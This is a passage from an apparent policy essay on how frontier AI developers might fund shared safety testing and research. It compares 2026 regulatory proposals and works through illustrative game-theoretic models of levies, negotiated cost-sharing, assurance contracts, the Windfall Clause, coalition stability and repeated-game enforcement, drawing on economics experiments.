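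It is less clear how much of Google's plan would be compulsory. Google says developers could eventually have to submit their models to audits against common standards. But in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

Hassabis set out his own version three weeks later. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said that independent experts should hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and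 the open-source community.

A few days after the essay, a similar plan emerged from inside the government. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and both AI developers and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Eastland and Cook could not establish who would fund the regulator or what tests it would run.

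| | Who pays | Who sits on the board | What is compulsory | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Industry, with no formula | Independent directors and industry representatives | Membership; audits possibly later | Standards and oversight of audits |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Nothing at first; later, passing tests before US release | Staff and computing power for testing |
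| White House plan, as reported by Eastland and Cook | Undecided | Not reported | Undecided | Safety checks on models; details undecided |
| Thomas | Suppliers of computing power, who pass on the cost | Independent majority of two or three; members elect the industry seats | Membership, levy, rules and inspection | Rule-writing, testing and inspection |

As far as their terms are known, these plans would pay for testing and supervision but little or no shared research into making models safer. Hassabis would only encourage developers to fund their own safety research properly. Better test methods are useful to every developer, so the plans would fund part of what a safety pool could cover. But much of the money would go to checking one company's model at a time, which protects the other developers from an accident but doesn't help them make their own models safer.

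None of the plans had become law by early December 2026. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September promising internal controls and outside audits, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. A presidential task force has 120 days from 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies have planned a body of their own.

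### Capture by those who pay

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, and the risk grows when those companies also fund the regulator. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms it oversees. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may have an interest in finding FINRA too lenient.

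FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Thomas wants a similar majority of independent members and would require both the industry members and the existing independent members to approve each new one. This would keep out people whom either group distrusts, but it would also let the industry members block a critic. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

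Capture by the developers would weaken the tests more than it would shrink the pool. An authority that served only its paying members would still collect the 2,500 that the five firms want as a group, but each developer gains from lenient tests of its own models.

Thomas replies that developers want their rivals scrutinized, and that because any given rule burdens some of them more than others, at least one will always want it enforced. This is plausible for rules that hurt one developer more than the rest, but less reassuring for a rule that would heavily burden all of them, because they could agree to keep it weak or never write it.

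Nguyen and colleagues therefore want industry to pay for shared testing tools and only neutral funders to pay for defining what counts as safe. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to developers' models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. This division fits the incentives in the five-firm model better than a single industry fund does, because developers share an interest in good tools but each has a private interest in a low standard.

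Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they should not replace public oversight. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent, despite his part in the White House plan, has also warned Congress about capture by large developers.

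A government agency is vulnerable to political control. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would therefore let only the private body's board remove board members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Choosing his design over an agency means, in part, accepting more influence from industry in order to have less from the president.

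### Rules that reach only part of the supply chain

The many companies that adapt a frontier developer's model for their own customers also affect how safe the final product is. An authority that regulates only some of the firms involved can make that product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a theoretical model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that builds on its work. The developer first invests in performance and safety, the specialist then adds to both, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either firm or from both.

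Suppose the finished product would reach a safety level of 10 without any rules, and the regulator orders the specialist to reach at least 9. This rule can lower the product's safety to 9. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 9 however little safety it inherits, so the developer can cut its own investment and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs rise with the square of investment, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both firms would have invested in safety and performance anyway.

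In Laufer and colleagues' model, rules that bind only the general-purpose developer never backfire. Suitably strict rules for both firms can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without fearing that the other will free ride. This supports compulsion in much the same way as the five-firm model does, though the rules studied are minimum standards rather than levies.

The 2026 proposals mostly regulate frontier developers, which is the safer place to start under this model. The exception is Thomas's plan for foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers have little reason to obey US rules, so he would make the American companies that deploy the models responsible for compliance. These companies could use only models from an approved list, tested at public expense, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards.

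A weak standard for that list could encourage the foreign developers to leave safety work to the companies that deploy their models, while a very strict one could lead those companies to abandon the models. The comparison with Laufer and colleagues' model is loose, because the developer in theirs earns a share of the final revenue, whereas a developer that gives its model away may have little stake in how well, or how safely, others use it.

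## The case for a negotiated agreement on contributions

A negotiated agreement can include foreign developers, which a US regulator cannot force to pay a levy. Developers can also negotiate one without waiting for Congress. If competition law allows it, five companies could settle their contributions among themselves, and each would know before signing how much it would pay and what the money would fund.

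Rivals also have reason to set their safety contributions themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. A body that set the safety contribution would therefore also influence how fast each developer could advance its capabilities and how many customers it could serve. Coalition parties in Europe refused to give a finance minister from another party that kind of control, but some accepted spending targets they had negotiated themselves.

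### Five firms with different stakes

So far the five firms in the model have all gained equally from the pool. Suppose instead that a pool of G million dollars is worth 2a√G million dollars a year to a firm, where a measures how much the firm has at stake. The firms' values of a, again illustrative, are 4, 6, 8, 14 and 18. They add up to 50, as the five equal stakes of 10 did before, so the best pool for the group is still $2,500 million.

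Without an agreement, a firm stops contributing once the pool reaches a². The fifth firm wants a pool of 324 and pays for all of it, because at that size another dollar in the pool is worth less than a dollar to each of the others. Its net gain is 324, while the fourth firm pays nothing and gains 504.

| Firm's stake (a) | Net gain with no deal | Net gain with an equal levy of 500 | Share in proportion to a | Net gain with that share | Most it would pay for a pool of 2,500 |
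|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 144 | −100 | 200 | 200 | 256 |
| 6 | 216 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 384 |
| 8 | 288 | 300 | 400 | 400 | 512 |
| 14 | 504 | 900 | 700 | 700 | 896 |
| 18 | 324 | 1,300 | 900 | 900 | 1,476 |

*Millions of dollars a year; illustrative figures.*

An equal levy of 500 would win a majority vote because three of the five firms gain, but it would leave the first two worse off than no deal. In a negotiation, those two can refuse. If shares are proportional to *a*, all five firms are better off than with no deal, and all five want the same pool of 2,500, as they do under a proportional levy.

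Many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. The maximum amounts the firms would pay add up to 3,524, which leaves a gain of 1,024 to bargain over. Proportional shares give the fifth firm 576 of this gain. If the five split it equally, the fifth would pay about 1,271 and the first 51. All five would prefer either division to no deal, but they would disagree about which to choose.

Rivalry complicates the bargain, but all five firms can still gain from an agreement. Suppose, as before, that each dollar a firm pays above its rivals' average also loses it a dollar's worth of competitive position. With proportional shares, the fifth firm then keeps 400 instead of 900, but it would keep only 162 without an agreement. The other four firms also still do better with the agreement than without it.

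### The terms they would have to settle

The firms would first have to agree on what counts as a contribution. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The monitoring benefits people outside the company if it stops an OpenAI model from attacking them, but it doesn't make a rival's model any safer. If the agreement counted this spending, OpenAI could claim a large contribution without putting anything into the pool.

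Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from serving customers, but that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and honest safety research can also advance capability. A strict agreement would count as contributions only the money, staff and computing time that a firm gives to the pool, and perhaps research that it shares with every other member.

The next element is the cost-sharing key, the formula that divides the bill. Like a levy, it needs a measurable substitute for each firm's stake. Equal shares are the simplest option but fail in the example. Revenue is easy to audit, at least for companies that publish accounts, but a research lab with few customers and a very dangerous model would pay little. Computing power is a better guide to a developer's ability to build such a model.

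A key can work even if it matches the firms' stakes only roughly. Charges of 250, 250, 500, 500 and 1,000 would be acceptable because each is less than the most that the firm would pay. But a key that diverges widely from the stakes could charge a firm more than its limit. If the first firm owned a fifth of the group's computing power, it would owe 500 under a key based on computing power, almost twice its limit of 256. The firms could avoid this by capping each member's charge.

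A developer could also pay its full share and then cut its own safety work by the same amount. To prevent this, the agreement could require each member to spend a minimum percentage of its research budget on safety, in addition to its payment into the pool. The members would then have to agree on what counts as safety work inside each company, where rivals can see much less than they can in the pool.

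Matching would let the firms build up the pool in steps. Suppose whenever one firm adds a dollar, the other four must add money in proportion to their own stakes. The first firm's dollar brings in another $11.50, while the fifth firm's brings in about $1.78. A firm that benefits less from each dollar in the pool therefore brings in more from the others with each dollar it adds, and all five want to keep contributing until the pool reaches 2,500.

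A government or foundation could offer to match contributions instead. If it added a dollar for every dollar from the firms, the fifth firm would double its payment to 648 and the pool would reach 1,296. An outside match is easier to arrange than a mutual one, but the other four firms would still free ride by paying nothing.

No member can fine another without its consent, so penalties need some backing. Each firm could deposit a year's contribution with a neutral third party and lose it if it failed to pay. Without rivalry this would be enough, because the fifth firm would gain only 540 by withholding its 900 while the others paid, and the first would gain only about 184 by withholding its 200. With rivalry these gains rise to 1,440 and 384, so the deposits would have to be larger. Companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, an advantage that the governments in the Stability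 and Growth Pact largely lacked. Such contracts are less useful against a signatory in a country whose courts won't cooperate.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A developer that pays first may find that nobody follows. An assurance contract removes this risk by making each pledge binding only if enough others pledge too. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Residents might refuse to help because they fear too few others will turn up and the work will be wasted, or because they expect the others to build the dike without them. Promising to start only if enough people volunteer addresses the fear of wasted work. To stop free riding as well, the town must require everyone to volunteer before work starts.

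The five firms could require all five to sign before the agreement takes effect. The first firm would then have to choose between 200 with the agreement and 144 without it. If the others would pay their shares regardless, it could instead keep about 384 by not contributing. The requirement works only if each firm believes the others would really let the agreement collapse. Such a contract also greatly reduces what a firm risks by cooperating when others do not, which is one of the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues identify.

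However, the last firm to sign has a strong bargaining position. If the first firm holds out, the other four stand to lose a total of 968 a year. The first firm knows that they would be better off paying its share of 200 themselves than losing the agreement.

Tabarrok identifies another weakness. If signing takes even a little time or money and each firm expects another to refuse, none will sign. His solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if the deal fails. Suppose a foundation offers $1 million to each firm that signs, payable only if some other firm refuses. A firm that expects a refusal will sign to collect the bonus, and one that expects everyone else to sign will also sign, because the agreement would fail without its signature. Signing is the better choice whatever the others do, and if all five sign, the foundation pays nothing.

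The bonus has to be small compared with the gains from the agreement. If it were more than 56 million, the first firm would prefer the agreement to fail. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives a general version of this condition, that total bonuses must not exceed the net value of the public good.

Tabarrok's result also depends on the project having a natural or known size. A testing centre that is useless until it is complete fits this better than open-ended research. In his basic version, the organiser also knows what the project is worth to each participant. When only the participants know this, the contract can often fail. In one of Tabarrok's examples, with many participants whose values are spread evenly between zero and one, an organiser seeking the highest profit requires about half of them to accept. The project then goes ahead only half the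 time, even though it is assumed to cost nothing to build. If the organiser can exclude everyone who does not pledge, all the participants accept, whatever the threshold. Developers could use this kind of contract for a testing method that they share only with members.

*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts raise little money when it is hard to identify people who value the good highly enough. This is less of a problem with five well-known developers than with a crowd of strangers, but the organiser would still have to guess how much each was willing to pay.

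In experiments, bonuses have helped. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) asked groups of ten students to fund projects worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student. A project needed pledges totalling 300 within two minutes, and if it fell short, everyone got their money back. Groups funded 43.5 per cent of projects with refunds alone and 60.5 per cent when students also received a bonus of 20 per cent of their pledges if a project failed. When the bonus applied only to pledges made in the first minute, groups funded 67.0 per cent, though chance could explain the difference between the two bonus schemes. Every project was worth at least 469 to the group, so even under the most successful scheme, groups failed to fund a third of worthwhile projects.

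A more recent experiment studied holdouts, who are in a similar position to the last firm to sign. Several owners had to agree to sell before a larger project could go ahead, but an owner earned more by refusing if enough others sold. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the second half of the sessions bonuses had raised agreements to sell by 35 per cent and nearly doubled how often the project reached its threshold.

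These results come from a small group of researchers, and Tabarrok, who invented the contract, co-wrote both studies. The students in the 2021 experiment earned about $26 each and did not compete outside the laboratory. Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might bargain harder.

Refunds may also matter less for some kinds of safety work. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) gave participants some return on every contribution and a higher one if the group reached a threshold. Almost all groups reached it, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. A partly funded safety research programme can likewise still produce useful results. Assurance contracts therefore look more valuable for a testing centre than for a general research fund.

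### Targets for spending

Most proposed targets apply to a developer's own safety work rather than a common pool. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

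An agreement to spend a given percentage on safety needs to specify what the percentage is measured against and where the money will come from. In Gan's reference case, a lab uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Safety gets about an eleventh of the computing power used for research. To raise that share to a third, the lab could move about 13 points from capability research, which would slow its progress. It could instead move 20 points from customers, who would lose almost half their computing power while capability research continued at full speed.

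Gan finds that customers are the cheaper source in the baseline if they can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs once the frontier is complete. Capability research becomes the cheaper source when it takes more than about 64 per cent of a lab's computing power. According to one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so cutting capability research would be cheaper for that lab. A single rule about where the money should come from might therefore suit some signatories and not others.

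More recent proposals tend to specify shares of computing power or set conditions for action. Gan describes a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, and set a monthly limit on risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold set in advance, companies should have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of such intervention would outweigh its costs.

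In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on the development of more powerful models. Developers would commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Do Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date. His proposal concerns the pace of development and includes no fund, but it would give developers a reason to pay for shared monitoring research, since progress in that research would let all of them move past the limits.

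### Promising away extreme profits

Developers could also agree in advance to give up part of the prize for winning. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a company's promise to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. Signing costs little today because most companies will probably never earn such profits.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether such a promise would make a race safer. In the model it uses, each firm trades speed for safety, the fastest firm wins, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. If the winner must donate some of the prize to causes that the losers also value, losing matters less, so firms can be more careful. If the winner must donate all of it, firms have no reason to cut safety to win.

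With two firms and the paper's standard settings, the chance of disaster is about 23 per cent without a clause and zero if the winner donates the whole prize. The firms are better off signing if they value donating the prize at least roughly 60 per cent as much as keeping it. Adding firms makes the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. With five firms, the same formulas put the chance of disaster at about 45 per cent without a clause, and firms would sign even if they valued donating the prize only a third as much as keeping it.

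Bova and colleagues make the clause an assurance contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm that discovered it was in the lead would often want to donate less, but in many of the cases they study it would still prefer the original clause to none. Making the winner pay is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such large profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

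The Windfall Clause reduces rivalry but does not fund a safety pool. The money arrives only after someone has won, too late to pay for research that would make the race safer. Free riding would also continue even if the rivalry ended.

Later ideas for sharing AI profits rely more on governments. In June 2026 Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to pay for a universal basic income. These ideas are meant to spread wealth and support people who lose work to AI, so they would fund safety research only if lawmakers set aside some of the money for it.

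### Where the bargaining could fail

Proportional shares, like a levy based on benefit, give each firm a reason to understate its stake. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point about public goods in general in 1954, writing that it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026).

Suppose each of the five firms declares its own a, and the agreement uses these declarations to set both the pool and the shares. If the others are honest, the fifth firm does best by declaring 2 instead of 18. The pool falls to 1,156, but the firm's payment drops from 900 to 68 and its net gain rises from 900 to 1,156. If every firm declares whatever serves it best, the pool is about 455, not far above the 324 it would reach with no agreement. The fourth firm would then be worse off than with no agreement.

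Economists have designed schemes that reward honest answers and fund the right amount of a public good, but they have also shown that these schemes generally fail if every participant must end up at least as well off as without the good. An agreement among rivals must meet that condition because any of them can refuse to sign. This favours a rough contribution formula based on revenue or computing power, which auditors can check, over a precise one based on what firms report about themselves.

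Firms also lose by delaying an agreement. David Hume argued that a thousand people could hardly agree on a shared project, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to others. Tabarrok (2017) quotes this argument in *Making Markets Work Better* in order to dispute it. Five firms should find it easier to agree than a thousand people would, but some lose more than others by waiting. Each year without a deal, the fifth firm loses 576 and the first only 56. If holding out for a year cut the first firm's contribution by 60 a year from then on, it would recover its loss within the following year. Firms that gain least from a deal are therefore in the strongest position to hold out for better terms.

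Even a good agreement can become outdated. If the stakes of all five firms double after they sign, the best pool rises to 10,000. The old pool of 2,500 would still give them a joint net gain of 7,500, compared with 5,904 if the agreement lapsed, but the fifth firm would get most of that extra gain. Once the stakes reached a little over 2.1 times their original level, the other four would gain more by letting the agreement lapse and leaving the fifth to pay alone. Scheduled reviews would therefore help keep members in the agreement and the target accurate, though each review would reopen the argument over shares.

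A percentage target needs fewer reviews than a fixed amount. In Gan's scenario a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed amount equal to 5 per cent of it today would be about 0.3 per cent in two years. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had this weakness because it covered only the computing power the company had already secured. Gan also finds that committing to a constant percentage before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside in the cases tested, unless the safety work also advances capability. However, the model contains only one regulated lab, with no rivals to renegotiate with.

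## The case that neither design works without public compulsion

If one firm refuses the agreement, the others may go ahead without it, and it then benefits from their spending for free. The bargaining discussed so far left out this possibility, because any refusal was assumed to mean no agreement. Delegation and negotiation both settle how much the members of a pool pay, but neither requires a firm to join.

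In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group will not pay for something that benefits all of them unless someone compels them or paying also brings them a private reward. He thought that large trade unions, for example, survived mainly because membership was compulsory. He allowed that small groups might manage without compulsion.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, reached a similar conclusion about states. No government can enforce a treaty between states, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, points out that a country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but cannot force it to defend itself or accept a punishment. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett,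 1994) models treaties both as a single decision to join and as a game that repeats forever, and finds that in both cases they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Rival developers in one country can enforce a signed contract in court, but the court will not compel them to sign one.

### How many firms stay in

Suppose k of the five identical firms form a pool. The members count the benefit to one another but not to outsiders, so one more dollar in the pool is worth 10k/√G to them as a group. They keep adding money until that value falls to one dollar, which happens when the pool reaches 100k². Each member pays 100k and nets 100k. Each outsider gets the same benefit without paying, so it nets 200k.

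| Members | Pool | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate choices) | 100 | – | – | 180 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 900 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | – |

*Millions of dollars a year; illustrative figures. Under separate choices, each firm pays 20.*

A member of the full pool nets 500, but if it leaves, the other four cut their payments to 400 and it nets 800. A member of a four-firm pool would also leave, since it would net 600 outside and only 400 inside. So would a member of a three-firm pool, which would net 400 outside and 300 inside. The last two firms stay, because if one left, the pool would fall back to 100 and that firm would net 180 instead of 200. No outsider joins them, since joining would cut its net from 400 to 300. The two firms are therefore a stable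 coalition, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Their pool is 400, compared with 2,500 for the full pool. In an industry of ten such firms, the stable coalition would still have two members, although the best pool would be 10,000.

The two members pay the same amount whether they negotiate or delegate. If they negotiate equal payments, they agree on 200 each. A manager who sets an equal levy of t serves them best by maximising 20√(2t) − t, which also gives t = 200. Negotiation and delegation lead to equal payments in a coalition of any size. Delegation may help a pool spend its money better or adapt faster, but a firm in the full pool can still net 800 by leaving.

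Barrett's example, which FAO works through, has ten identical countries that reduce a shared pollutant. Three of them form a stable treaty, and a fourth would earn 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. The treaty raises the combined net benefit of all ten from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000, so the treaty closes about 12 per cent of the gap. The two-firm pool closes 44 per cent, though that would drop to 21 per cent with ten firms.

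The number of countries in a stable treaty depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. In one version of Barrett's model, it can be anything from none to all. But when many countries are involved, large treaties are stable only where cooperation adds very little. With so many countries, one country's departure barely hurts the rest, so they have little reason to respond and it goes almost unpunished.

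In the five-firm model, rivalry leaves the number of members at two but makes each pay much less. If a firm again loses a dollar of competitive position for each dollar it spends above its rivals' average, the two members fund a pool of only about 131. Each member nets about 114, while each outsider nets about 261.

Differences between firms make it easier to see who would start a pool. With the unequal stakes from the negotiated agreement, the two firms with the most at stake could fund 1,024 between them, still well short of 2,500. The smaller of the two would take part only if it paid no more than 392, because it nets 504 by leaving everything to its larger rival.

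### Requiring everyone to sign

A clause that cancels the agreement unless all five firms sign works only if each firm believes the other four would cancel if it refused. But those four would net 400 each by going ahead without the fifth, compared with 180 each by cancelling. If they went ahead, the firm that refused would get 800, so a firm that foresees this has no reason to sign.

The four firms could try to bind themselves in advance. Each might deposit more than 220, the amount it gains by going ahead without the fifth firm, and forfeit the deposit if it did so. But once the fifth firm had refused, all four would want to cancel the arrangement. An outside party would have to hold the deposits and have a reason to enforce the forfeiture, such as the right to keep the money.

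Most environmental treaties set a minimum number of members to take effect. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain this in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* with a model in which countries choose the minimum themselves. Some countries still stay out, but the binding minimum keeps the others in. Developers could likewise require four signatures instead of five. If the clause were binding, each of the four would know that its departure would end the agreement, and the pool would be 1,600. The average net gain across the five firms would be 480, slightly below the 500 they would get if all five joined. The firms would still have to agree on which one could stay out.

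In experiments, people often carry out the threat that the four firms would drop. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment in which groups of four played 20 rounds, and each person received 20 points per round. Every point contributed to the pool returned 0.4 points to each of the four. Players first said whether they were willing to commit all their points. The willing players then voted on whether to form an organisation. If they agreed unanimously, each of them had to contribute all 20 points, and together they were charged 2 points for the organisation. Players who had declined could contribute any amount.

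If players cared only about their own points, the clearest prediction was that three would commit and the fourth would free-ride. But 83 per cent of the organisations that formed included all four players. When all four were willing to join, they formed an organisation 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when only three were willing. In a second version, each contributed point returned 0.65 points to every player. Three members could earn about 38 points each by going ahead, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, but they did so in only 37 per cent of cases. The actual gain from going ahead was smaller than the difference between those figures, because groups without an organisation still contributed 8.5 points a head on average.

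The 2006 draft by Kosfeld and colleagues describes four groups round by round. In each, one player dropped out, and the other three refused to form a smaller organisation and contributed less. If another round followed, the player rejoined. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute such refusals to a dislike of unfairness. A company's directors might find it harder to give up $220 million a year to punish a rival for dropping out.

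The experiment supports Olson as well as his critics. In the first version, average contributions more than doubled, from 5.0 to 10.6 points, when players could form an organisation, but they formed one in only 43 per cent of rounds. In the second version they formed one in 60 per cent of rounds, but contributions rose less, and chance could explain the rise. Members of an organisation also could not cheat, because the experimenters guaranteed payment. Real developers would need a court or some other enforcer to guarantee it.

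### Paying because rivals can stop paying

Firms that contribute every year can punish a cheat by withholding their own money later. Suppose all five pay 500 a year and everyone sees at once who has paid. If any firm fails to pay, all five go back to separate choices for good. A firm that cheats nets 894 this year and 180 in each later year. If it values a dollar next year at δ times a dollar today, it keeps paying as long as

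500/(1 − δ) ≥ 894 + 180δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is about 0.55 or more. With rivalry, a company that cheats nets 1,394 and then 95 a year, so δ must be about 0.69 or more. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of 0.91, well above both thresholds.

Cheating is more attractive in a race with a decisive winner, because the race may end next year, and the pool with it, so a firm gives less weight to future punishment. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, cooperation fails once the yearly chance that the race ends exceeds about 39 per cent, or 24 per cent with rivalry. If everyone knows which year will be the last, nobody pays in that year, since no punishment can follow. Nobody then has a reason to pay the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

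A large enough prize could also make cheating worthwhile. Going back to separate choices costs a firm 320 a year, which is worth 3,200 today at the same discount rate. A firm that cheats gains 394 at once, so it would need only about 2,806 more to profit. It would gain enough if diverting its contribution to its own products raised its chance of winning a $300 billion prize by one percentage point. If it won, it might also no longer need anything from the rivals it had cheated.

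Askell and colleagues (2019) thought the argument that the AI race has a definite finishing line was speculative. Developers might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would leave more time for punishment to work. But Askell and colleagues also cite research finding that endless races tend to produce one entrenched leader, which would have less to fear from the others. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) doubts that AI companies meet the usual conditions for lasting cooperation, which are patience, a game with no fixed end and actions that everyone can observe.

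The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe. Like cancelling the agreement, it would cost the other four firms 220 a year each, so they would rather carry on without the cheat. A milder punishment avoids this problem. Suppose the cheat must pay 500 a year for two years while the other four pay only 100 each. The pool is then 900, and the four still net 500 each, so they have no reason to forgive early. The cheat nets 100. If it refuses to pay, it nets 400 that year and the two-year punishment starts again. A firm with a δ of about 0.87 or more would accept the punishment, and would prefer not to cheat in the first place.

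Five patient firms could therefore sustain the full pool without a common authority, at least when they can observe one another perfectly. This fits a later paper by Barrett, *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), which proves Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation by themselves. It also finds that what counts as small depends on the problem, since three countries can be too many for some problems while 200 can be few enough for others. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes full cooperation easier to sustain but does not guarantee it.

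People punish free riders even when it costs them money. In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, groups of four played with the same 20 units and return of 0.4 as in the first version of the organisation experiment. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could spend one unit to take three from someone else. The groups changed every round, so a punisher would not meet the same person again and could not profit from that person's better behaviour. About three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 units in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. Kosfeld and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirmed the effect, though some found limits.

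Fehr and Gächter's players could take money from one another without consent, but a developer cannot fine a competitor that never joined the pool. The developer can stop contributing or stop sharing, but either step may also hurt firms that paid.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies competing in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum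 of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. A person's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The next two findings come from exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned test. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust.

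These players responded to what their rivals did, and repeated cooperation depends on such responses. But responding to rivals can also spread carelessness, and a firm that is losing may care little about later punishment. Each race in the experiment had only two players, no shared fund and no danger to anyone except the risk-taker, so the results are better evidence about racing than about pooling.

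### When the danger has a known threshold

Some shared projects are useless until they are complete, which can give firms a reason to pay without any threat. The testing centre described earlier costs 300 and is worth 100 to each of the five firms. If each has promised 60 and the centre cannot be built for less, a firm that withdraws saves 60 and loses 100. A firm could still refuse at the outset and let the other four build the centre for 75 each. Three firms would gain nothing by building it at 100 each, so each of the four knows that the project depends on its money, and the centre gets built with one free rider.

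Uncertainty about the cost can destroy this incentive. Suppose the firms know only that the centre will cost between $200 million and $400 million, with every figure equally likely, and must pay before they find out. Another $1 million then raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, which is worth only $500,000 to the firm that pays it. So no firm pays, even though all five would gain if each paid $80 million and made success certain. The incentive returns only if the firms can narrow the range of possible costs to less than $100 million.

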